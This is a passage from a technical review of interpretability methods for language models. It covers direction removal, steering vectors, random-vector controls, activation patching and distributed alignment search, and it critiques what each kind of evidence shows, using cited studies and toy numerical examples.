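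To remove the direction $u$, Jalal-Kamali subtracted the state's component along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The component was subtracted at all 80 layers because later layers could otherwise write it back. Requests for clarification fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. When the two halves of the data were swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. When a random direction was removed instead, the counts were 19 and 23. The direction therefore carries most, but not all, of this behaviour.

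Some of the 9 and 5 surviving cases could be due to error in the estimated vectors rather than a separate mechanism. The vectors from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.82, so each is an imperfect estimate. If their errors are independent and equally large, each has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.82} = 0.91$ with the true direction both estimate. Removing such an estimate leaves $1 - 0.82$, or 18%, of a state's component along the true direction. Repeating the removal with a vector built from more requests would show how many cases are due to this remainder.

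### What removal can establish

Removing a direction tests whether a task depends on it, and the test is most informative when the experimenter predicts which tasks should suffer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether models trained on images use what they learned from the images when reasoning about text. They removed the direction in Chameleon-7B that separates the average text token from the average image token. When they did this at layer 5, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points on a written navigation task but rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered navigation accuracy by about 2 points.

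Random directions are a weaker control for removal than they seem. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of a state's squared length, so removing it changes the state very little. A direction that separates two kinds of input can contain far more. Zhang and colleagues therefore also removed other directions that accounted for as much of the states' squared length as theirs did. Across the first eight layers, the spatial task lost 15.2 points more than the symbolic one when they removed their direction, but 1.9 points less when they removed the matched directions. Jalal-Kamali did not match the random direction in this way, although removing it did change the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

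The result also depends on the layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) removed the direction that distinguishes Chinese from English in a small Qwen model. Removal in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese in the output at 0.890, while removal at layer 24, the last layer, cut it to 0.176. Later layers may be able to rebuild the direction from the rest of the state, so the high share after removal at a middle layer does not show that the model can do without it. At the last layer, removal acts almost directly on the scores of Chinese and English words, so the drop there is weak evidence about how the model determined the output language.

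Finally, a removal test needs new data and must measure the model's own behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed three directions from the states of a model answering medical questions. The accuracy of a classifier that read those states fell from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find the directions, but by only 0.2 points on new data. Even a large drop on new data would have shown only that the classifier needed the directions. Adding the directions did not reliably change the model's answers.

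### What random vectors control for

Experimenters who add a vector usually compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used this control and two stricter ones in 109 settings. One built vectors from the same examples after shuffling their labels, and the other matched vectors by how much they disturbed the output on unrelated prompts. Average-difference vectors produced a mean gain of 0.124 in the target behaviour on held-out items, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. The other controls also stayed near zero. The evidence varied by setting, with the real vector exceeding the 97.5th percentile of its random controls in 72.5% of them. Each comparison used only 20 random vectors.

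A single random vector is rarely enough as a control. *GEMS* (2026) measured how often steering raised the probability of a target group of words. Across 18 combinations of random seed and condition, the rate for random vectors ranged from 10% to 76% and averaged about 48%, while the chosen vectors averaged 77%. A comparison with only the most successful random vector would have shown almost no difference.

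Random vectors can also push behaviour in a particular direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards social events. At the two highest strengths, the random vector made these events 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points less common than no steering did. The events were 23.7 and 33.9 points more common with the chosen vector than with the random one, but only about 17 and 26 points more common than with no steering. Reporting both comparisons avoids counting the random vector's effect as part of the chosen vector's.

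Sometimes the chosen vector does no better than a random one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make a model answer correctly, and none worked consistently on held-out questions. One of them, a small trained module, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. Twelve tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the training result alone would have been badly misleading.

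Steering can work even with a random direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength but could become effective when a learned rule set the strength for each input. The rule then contains most of the information about the concept, and the direction mainly has to be one that later layers respond to. Success with input-dependent strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself carries the concept.

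A vector can outperform random vectors without affecting the intended concept. In a multiple-choice test, for example, it might push the model towards the letter A. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checked this by reversing which letter stood for which answer. After subtracting the effect of random vectors, the standardised effect averaged 4.94 with the original letters and 0.00 with the reversed ones. The effect should have stayed near 4.94 if the vectors affected only the meaning of the answer, and changed to about −4.94 if they affected only the letter. An average of zero suggests a mixture of the two, either within each vector or across the models and concepts tested. The comparison with random vectors could not have revealed this, because random vectors don't systematically push the model towards a particular letter or meaning.

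### Different behaviours at different strengths

The sweep over clarifying questions changed one behaviour steadily, but Hewitt's vector for four tasks at four strengths shows that this need not happen. A simple mechanism can produce such an effect. Let $x$ be the state's value along a direction, and suppose that a later layer computes

$$t_k(x) = \max(0, x-k+1) - 2\max(0, x-k) + \max(0, x-k-1)$$

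This function is zero up to $x = k-1$, rises to 1 at $x = k$, and returns to zero at $x = k+1$. A feed-forward step can build it from three simple units. If $t_1$ promotes negative sentiment and $t_2$, $t_3$ and $t_4$ promote three other tasks, a state that starts at zero will produce a different task at each strength from 1 to 4. An experiment at strength 1 alone would suggest that the direction stands for negative sentiment.

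Hewitt disputes the objection that vectors found by gradient descent are unnatural and so have little bearing on how models represent concepts. He argues that average differences are no more natural, since averages of states in high-dimensional spaces are also odd objects, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely, and accepts that a suitable definition may exist.

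The argument from performance seems irrelevant, because better steering is evidence that a vector can control the model's output, and the objection is about whether the model itself uses the direction. Average differences can also be called natural in one clear sense, because they are averages of changes that real prompts cause in the model. A workable definition of "natural" might therefore require an edited state to have a value along the direction that ordinary prompts also produce. Many average-difference vectors would fail this test at high strengths, and some trained vectors might pass it.

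Hewitt also discusses an essay by Africa arguing that average-difference vectors should work partly because they are natural in some sense. He sees some merit in this intuition but thinks trained vectors work better. He accepts that his examples do not refute the weak linear representation hypothesis, since some directions may still behave linearly.

Steering can cause a similar switch along directions that nobody trained to produce several behaviours. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used directions from sparse autoencoders, which break states down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One direction in Gemma-2-2B was most active on text in which the model disclaims having human experiences. Steering along it at a strength of −200, about a quarter of the typical state's length, replaced the disclaimer with coherent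 text in a collective "we" voice. Steering along a direction in a Qwen model caused a similar switch to a contemplative voice, but only a minority of samples were fully coherent.

It is unclear how common such switches are. A planned search through 50 Qwen directions found no others that left the text coherent, because the text degraded before the steering was strong enough to change its style. Standard checks for repetition and unusual length missed much of this damage. They passed some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal, so a steering study's claim that text stayed fluent should be treated with caution if it rests on those checks alone.

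### Different vectors with the same effect

The opposite problem is that many different vectors may produce the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering results cannot identify a unique direction. To first order, adding $\alpha v$ to a state changes the logits by $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from that state to the logits. If another vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

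$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

They tested this on five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector perpendicular to $v$ barely changed how classifiers rated the output. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, both below the conventional 0.2 cutoff for a negligible difference. Classifiers also gave similar ratings to output steered with average-difference vectors and output steered with vectors along the direction of greatest variation, although the cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

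The proof is sound for a single prompt, but extending it to all prompts requires more, because the Jacobian changes with context. A $v_0$ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Only vectors with no effect on any prompt are interchangeable across all prompts, and there may be far fewer of these. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of dimensions are inert, but they base this on how little the states vary along them, and a model could respond strongly to a change that ordinary prompts never cause. They acknowledge that they have not checked whether the Jacobian maps these dimensions to zero.

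Their measurements show that the perpendicular vectors did affect the output. For sentiment in Llama, steering moved the logits by 87.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 61.8. For truthfulness in Qwen, the distances were 113.1 and 118.2. The vectors were therefore equivalent only by the classifiers' ratings. Equal ratings can also mean that neither vector had much effect, so such comparisons need an unsteered baseline.

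Even given these objections, a successful steering vector can contain a large part that is irrelevant to the behaviour, and success alone doesn't show which part matters. Low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore poor evidence that they work differently.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, provide more direct evidence for this. They built refusal vectors by three methods, one that averages differences and two that involve training. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects through the model overlapped by about 90%. About a tenth of the model's connections could reproduce 85% of a vector's effect, and the connections identified for one vector worked nearly as well for the others. Most entries in each vector could be set to zero with little loss, and the entries that mattered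 overlapped between vectors more than expected by chance.

Cheng and colleagues also traced how the vectors work. Attention scores determine how much each position receives from the others, and attention values determine what it receives. Freezing the scores barely weakened steering, but freezing the values at their unsteered levels reduced its effect by 64%. Much of this reduction comes from the added vector's direct contribution to the values, which is the same for every prompt apart from a scaling factor. Removing only that contribution reduced the effect by 47%. Refusal steering therefore works mainly by changing the content that attention heads pass on, and changes in which positions they attend to matter little. The study covered only one concept, at one layer in each of three models, so other concepts may work differently.

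### Prompts that move the wrong way

Even a vector with a clear average effect may fail on many individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of two-option questions about models' behaviour and personality. They measured how the margin between the two answers changed as steering strength rose from −1.5 to 1.5. In many of the datasets where steering worked worst, it pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the prompts.

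Answer format explained part of the variation. In one dataset, steering worked better when the intended answer was labelled B, and in another when it was labelled A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when building the vectors. Balancing keeps a preference for one letter out of the average difference, but later layers can still respond differently to the same vector when the letters change. The two models tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, also tended to be easy or hard to steer on the same datasets.

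*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result for the Llama model. At strength 1, about a third of prompts moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. A vector whose effects were symmetrical around zero would move 50% the wrong way, so in the worst datasets the vector did no better than chance on this measure. If effects within a dataset follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 2.3 times the average effect when a third of prompts move the wrong way, and about half the average effect when 3% do.

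To first order, adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the margin of prompt $i$ by $\alpha\, w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is the gradient of that margin. If $w_i \cdot v$ is negative, the margin moves the wrong way, and a moderate increase in strength moves it further. Very large strengths can overcome this, but the vector may then outweigh the prompt. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted their margins, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

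Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training data predicted steering success. The first was how closely the individual pair differences agreed with their average, as the theory section described. The second was how well the vector separated positive from negative examples, measured as the distance between the two groups' averages along the vector divided by the spread within each group. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the difference between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering quality across 50 behaviours. This is compatible with the second finding because that study did not divide the difference by the spread, and a large difference separates two groups poorly if each group is widely scattered.

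*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looked for patterns among prompts on which steering had failed. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family, the prompt's state had a negative value along the vector before steering. The paper concludes that the model does not encode the concept for these prompts. A simpler possibility is that they needed a larger push, because success meant making the target word the model's top prediction and they started further from that threshold, as in Example B. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the model was highly sensitive to any disturbance of its state.

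A fixed vector is unsuited to some goals, even when the model represents them well. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered models along directions related to whether their reasoning was correct. Steering at more points changed more answers, but the additional changes were mainly for the worse. This failure is not evidence that the model lacks information about correctness, because a general push towards "correct" doesn't contain the answer to any particular problem.

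Such results are much easier to interpret when a paper reports corrected and spoiled answers separately. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this for a vector that makes a model rely more on the text it is given. At a strength of 20, the vector corrected 10.2% of answers and spoiled none, which recovered 35.0% of the gain from training the model for the same purpose. At 25, it corrected 11.7% and spoiled 1.5%. A matched random vector corrected 1.5% and spoiled 2.9%, so its net effect was slightly harmful.

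### Angle and length

One reason for uneven results is that the same strength makes a different change to each state. Adding a vector alters both the state's direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two. Let $r$ be the state's length and $c$ its cosine similarity with the steering direction $u$, which has length one. After adding $\alpha u$, the cosine becomes

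$$c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha rc + \alpha^2}}$$

where the denominator is the new length. As the theory section showed, the same vector turns a short state further than a long one. It also lengthens the short state by a larger share. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a state lengthens it by 41% if its length was 10, but by only 12% if its length was 20.

Aparin and Gaintseva first tested whether a state's direction or its length contains the concept. They trained probes on states from seven models, using data about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the states' directions did almost as well as probes given the full states, while those given only the lengths did little better than chance.

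Length still affected how well the model worked. To set the cosine to a target $\gamma$, one can rotate the state without changing its length or add a multiple of $u$, which generally lengthens the state when the target is high. Both methods give the state the same direction, but at high targets rotation damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text and its general knowledge much more. In a further test with $\gamma = 0.7$, making the rotated state 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 points.

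Their explanation is that strong rotation leaves too little room for the rest of the information in the state. For a state that starts perpendicular to $u$, rotating to a cosine of 0.7 with $u$ shrinks everything else by 29%, while adding enough of $u$ to reach the same angle leaves everything else intact and makes the state 40% longer. But normalisation removes differences in length before the next attention step, so that step receives practically the same input either way. The difference must come later, when each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The same output changes the direction of a longer state less, which may limit how strongly later layers react to the edit. All of these tests steered at a single layer, three quarters of the way through each model, and a longer state might be less helpful when steering at an earlier layer.

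Strength alone does not describe a steering edit fully enough to compare it with patching. A whole-state patch copies both the direction and the length of a state that a real prompt produced, but adding a vector chosen to match the source state's angle may leave the edited state much longer or shorter than the source.

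## Evidence from replacing whole states: what it shows and where it misleads

Patching a whole state requires no fitting and no choice of direction or strength, and the model computed every inserted value on a real prompt. The patched run can still be unusual, because it combines one prompt's state at the patched place with the other prompt's states everywhere else.

The patch copies everything that differs between the two prompts at that place. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original shows where it tracks the language. Patching also misses whatever the two prompts share. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" won't reveal the components that determine that the answer is a country,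 since they act the same way in both runs. A successful patch therefore shows that some difference between the prompts is present at this place and affects the answer, but not which direction holds that difference or whether it is the concept the experimenter had in mind.

### Sentiment or word choice?

The two film reviews used so far have this problem. Replacing "terrible" with "great" changes both the word and the opinion of the film. Suppose a patch at the final "is" raises the margin between "good" and "bad" by 5. This could be because the patched state carries the opinion of the film, or only because it carries the word "great", which often appears near "good" in ordinary text.

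A better pair uses the same words in both prompts and changes only what they describe. Each prompt below continues with "Conclusion: the film is", and the margin changes are invented:

| Base | Source | Margin change |
|---|---|---|
| The trailer was great but the film was terrible. | The trailer was terrible but the film was great. | 4 |
| The film was terrible but the trailer was great. | The film was great but the trailer was terrible. | 1 |

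Both prompts in each row contain "great" and "terrible" once, so the presence of a word can't explain the effect. Word order could explain it in the first row, where the source ends on "great" and a model that copied the latest adjective would pass the test. In the second row the source ends on "terrible", so copying would push the margin the other way. If the two influences add, the opinion of the film contributes (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the order contributes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5.

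The better pair also tests a narrower claim, that the model connects an opinion with the film. It doesn't test general sentiment, because the text as a whole is equally positive in both prompts. A useful control for general sentiment is a source review that says "awful" instead of "terrible". This shows how far changing a word moves the margin when the opinion stays the same, although it can't separate the effect of a positive opinion from that of a positive word.

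Published pairs are often confounded in similar ways. In Venkatesh's PhD example, the event changes along with the mood. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used pairs such as "Instructions to plant a bomb" and "Instructions to plant a flower", where the one word that differs changes the topic as well as the harmfulness. The paper's 50 refusal pairs each change a different word, so individual topics should largely average out, but anything that harmful words have in common, such as an association with violence, would remain.

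*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) reports an experiment close to the synonym control. Poonia and Jain told three small models to answer multiple-choice questions as personas such as a "good student" or an "Asian student", then patched layer outputs between prompts that differed only in the persona word. In all three models, patching between "good" and "sharp" had a noticeably smaller effect than patching between most other pairs, which suggests that the patches transferred meaning and not just word identity.

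Their choice of questions makes another result harder to interpret. Patching from a neutral persona into a racial one improved the answers, which they take as evidence that the racial persona introduces a bias that hampers reasoning. But they patched only on questions that the neutral persona had answered correctly and the racial persona incorrectly. A patch from almost any source should help on such questions, and selecting questions with the opposite pattern could have made the neutral persona look harmful.

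### The same information in different places

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with obvious one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. On 250 prompts, Rana replaced the base run's state at the position where the answer begins with the state from a source run that lacked this instruction, one layer at a time. Through layer 17, this changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. On the prompts where the model had obeyed, the patch raised the probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, but by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

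Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching there replaces everything the output depends on, and 0.38 is the average difference between running the prompts with and without the instruction. The earlier layers are more informative. The patch recovers less than a fifth of that difference at layer 25 and 63% at layer 26, so when the model obeys, the instruction affects the answer position mostly in the last two layers.

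The model may already have processed the instruction in the early layers, even though patching the answer position there had no effect. The words "Do not use the word Paris" still have their own states at their own positions. As Rana points out, later layers can read the instruction from there, whatever the experimenter has put at the answer position. Patching the instruction's positions would test this, but the source prompt has no instruction, so it has no matching positions. A source prompt that forbids an unrelated word with the same number of tokens would provide them.

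On the prompts where the model disobeyed, the patch lowered the forbidden word's average probability by up to 0.15. Rana concludes that naming the word had primed the model to say it. But this average depends heavily on which failures were sampled. Rana grouped prompts by how likely the word was without the instruction and patched equal numbers from five groups. In the group where the word was least likely, the instruction raised its probability by 0.41 in failures. This group made up a fifth of the patched failures but only 62 of all 624 failures. In the group where the word was most likely, which had 438 of the 624 failures, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.19. At the last layer, patching a typical failure would therefore raise the word's probability.

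Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, followed information from one set of positions to another. Their model, Laya, is a bidirectional encoder with 421 million parameters, in which positions can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It generates no text. It takes a text, a question and several answer options as input, each option with a name and a description, and scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. When Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name 59% of the time, even though its description was now wrong.

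For patching, the base prompt had the swapped names and the source prompt had the original ones. Recovery is measured on the margin of the option with the correct description:

| States replaced | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% | 0% |
| Markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Descriptions | −4% | −5% | −4% | −1% | 0% |
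| All three | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patching only the names at layer 24 would have no effect, because the markers already hold the information from them. At layer 12 that information has not yet reached the markers, so patching only the markers would have almost no effect. The information is in the model throughout, and patching both together recovered at least 86% at every layer, including on question types not used to select components. Some of the shortfall at early layers may come from names with different numbers of tokens in the two prompts, which Khan and colleagues could not patch.

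Blocking attention gave a consistent result. When Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from attending to their own names in layers 14 to 17, the share of answers that followed the name fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%.

Patching can miss information that a model relies on, such as the descriptions. Replacing their states recovered nothing at any layer, but both prompts contain the same descriptions, so the patch had little to transfer. When Khan and colleagues instead blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the share of answers that followed the name rose from 75.0% to 90.6% on the held-out question types.

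### How the corruption and the measure change the result

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise, as early patching studies did, and swapping key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored the outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked around layer 16, and this peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping concentrated the effect more than noise did.

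Noise may damage parts of the model that have nothing to do with the missing fact. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Attention heads called name movers copy the right answer, "Mary", to the output. On intact prompts, 58% of their attention went to "Mary". With noise on the second "John", the two names received 26% and 21%. Restoring the values from the earlier heads that guide the name movers recovered 104% of the margin after a word swap but only 49% after noise. Low recovery after noise can therefore mean the noise broke something else, even if the restored component contains the right information.

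The result also depends on which words are swapped. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three main name movers when they changed the second "John" to "Mary". When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary" to other names, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

The measure can even change which position looks most important. On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens:

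| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

In the same model, the last token appears to matter more than four times as much as the middle tokens in one cell and less than they do in another.

Another problem is that probability can't fall below zero. In the John and Mary sentences, swapping the second name left the right answer with an average probability of 0.03, so a head that works against this answer could lower its probability by no more than 0.03. Measuring the margin revealed both heads known to work against the right answer, but measuring probability revealed only one. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and measuring it revealed neither head.

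The same problem may affect Rana's early layers. A patch that raised a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.005 would count as a change of less than 0.01, even though it raised the word's log-odds by almost 4. The patches through layer 17 might therefore have had effects that a margin would have shown.

Restoring several layers together can also exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts with noise and measured the effect by probability, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers produced a peak 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects. One likely reason is that restoring the layers together stops information from the base prompt from re-entering between them. The layers may also do something together that none does alone. In either case, the peak reflects the combined effect of all five layers rather than the effect of the central one.

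### Restoring, breaking and backup components

Restoring a component also restores the effects of every earlier component it depends on, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In Laya, for example, replacing the markers at layer 20 recovered 97% of the margin without any change to the names, although the information in the markers had come from the names. Restoring can therefore identify a late step that is sufficient but miss the earlier steps that led to it.

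Patching in the other direction, to see what breaks the behaviour, can reveal those earlier steps unless other components compensate. When researchers removed a name mover from GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally contribute little to the task began to perform its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that added 3 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.9. They note that an effect of this size usually remains visible. But a study that counted only changed answers could miss it.

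Redundancy can hide an effect even if no component changes its behaviour. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, removing any single attention head reduced name-following by at most 8.8 percentage points. Removing the 20 most important heads reduced it only from 75.0% to 65.0% on the held-out question types, whereas blocking all attention from the markers to their names in layers 14 to 17 reduced it to 19.4%.

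Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya with randomised names, and it followed the wrong name in only 11% of cases. Their two models of this kind still used the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. When the researchers blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions, name-following rose to between 56% and 58%.

The effect of a simple representation can also be spread across many components. In the $D_8$ puzzle of *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, removing any single component reduced the effect of the two-dimensional edit by at most 24%. Failing to find one crucial head is therefore not evidence against a small shared subspace.

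### Are places found by patching good places to steer?

Many researchers, including Venkatesh, choose their steering layer on the assumption that the places where patching has a large effect are also good places to steer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this assumption for attention heads using generative causal mediation. Given a prompt that asks for prose, they replace one head's output with its value from a prompt that asks for verse. They then measure how much more likely the full verse response becomes relative to the prose response. They rank all the heads by this measure and steer the top ones.

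They tried this in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, on refusal, flattery and verse. On average, steering succeeded 40% of the time at heads chosen by patching, 34% at heads chosen by linear probes and 27% at random heads. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The averages cover many steering strengths and numbers of heads, including settings that steer every head, where the method of selection can't matter, so they understate how much selection helps when steering only a few heads.

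Heads chosen by setting each head's output to zero did no better than random ones, at 26%. The heads a model most needs are apparently not always the best places to add a behaviour, although zero may also be too unnatural a value to rank heads fairly. Patching also failed in some cases. On verse in the Qwen model, when the experimenters replaced the chosen heads' outputs with their averages over verse prompts, heads chosen by patching succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 45% for heads chosen by probes.

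Choosing heads was often unnecessary. In some models and tasks, adding the average difference to every head at strength 1 worked about as well as steering selected heads more strongly, and it did little damage to general knowledge. For flattery, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed on all the prompts used to build the vectors. Successful steering at a patched site is therefore weak evidence that the concept is there, unless steering elsewhere fails.

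Nadaf compared layers instead of heads. The table shows the layers where patching first recovered more than half of the answers and the average layer at which adding a function vector worked best:

| Models | Patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B, both versions | 14–22 | 13.2 |

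Nadaf regards this as substantial agreement. But steering works best slightly before the patching range in three of the rows, and more than 12 layers before it in the instruction-tuned Llama.

The experiment's design may explain this order. Nadaf patched between two runs that each contained a function vector, one built from the right prompt template and one from another template. If the prompts were otherwise the same and both vectors were added at the same layer, the two runs had identical states before that layer, so patching there could have had no effect. The patches show where an added vector's effects appear, but an unsteered model may keep its own task information elsewhere. Steering can also work where an ordinary patch does almost nothing, as in the reversed gap described earlier.

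*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, suggests why some well-located sites are hard to steer. Some layers write a fixed sign, and subtracting their contribution works. Others amplify a sign that is already present, which makes steering harder. Suppose an amplifying layer triples its input, turning −1 into −3 and −2 into −6. Adding 4 afterwards corrects the sign in the first case but not the second, whereas a patch from a correct run supplies the right value in both. A fixed vector also shifts correct minus signs toward plus. The study's steering results indicate that the sign directions it found do not separate correct minus signs from wrong ones, so no steering strength along them would fix only the errors.

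## Evidence from replacing one learned direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is designed to combine the natural values of a whole-state patch with the single direction of a steering vector. It is a directional patch whose direction is found by training instead of averaging. If patching one trained direction had as much effect as patching the whole state, that would seem to settle whether the direction carries the concept.

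### How DAS finds a direction

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023. The experimenter starts with a hypothesis about a variable that the model computes, such as whether a review is positive, and collects pairs of prompts that differ in it. The hypothesis also predicts the answer the model should give if this variable alone took its source value. For the film reviews, that is simply the source prompt's answer. Training starts from a random direction $u$ of length one and repeats four steps:

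1. Run the model on both prompts and record the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place.
2. Replace the base state's component along $u$ with the source state's, which gives $h_b + [u \cdot (h_s - h_b)]\,u$.
3. Run the remaining layers and compute the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(\text{predicted answer})$.
4. Adjust $u$ slightly to lower the loss, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

The experimenter then tests $u$ on new pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the predicted answer. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the general version of this method. A trained matrix transforms the state so that each variable in the hypothesis has its own block of dimensions, and a spare block holds everything irrelevant.

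A DAS direction depends on how later layers respond to the edit as well as on the states, while an average difference depends only on the states. Training therefore selects the DAS direction for the same effect that the experiment then measures.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose that a state has two numbers. Switching the prompt changes only the first, so the pair difference is $D = (1, 0)$. The later layers read only the second, so the gradient of the margin is $w = (0, 1)$. A whole-state patch changes the margin by $w \cdot D = 0$. Now patch along the direction halfway between the two, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

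$$(u \cdot D)\,u = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1, 1) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right), \qquad w \cdot \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12$$

The margin rises by 1/2, although copying the entire state doesn't change it. Makelov and colleagues call the first part of $u$ *causally disconnected*, because it doesn't affect the output, and the second part *dormant*, because it would affect the output but doesn't vary across the prompts. Patching along either part alone has no effect. Patching along $u$ works because the difference in the first number determines how far the patch moves the second.

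They found a direction like this in GPT-2 small. They paired prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with copies in which the first two names were swapped. The right answer is "Mary" in both. The model uses an internal signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair, and the name mover heads then attend to the name in the other position. Copying only this signal between the two prompts should make the model answer "John".

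Because both prompts have the same answer, dividing by the effect of switching the prompt would make no sense here. Makelov and colleagues instead report how much of the original margin a patch removes. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and 200% would reverse the margin completely. They trained one direction on the activations inside layer 8's feed-forward step and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token, and tested them on new names, objects, places and templates:

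| What the patch replaces | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

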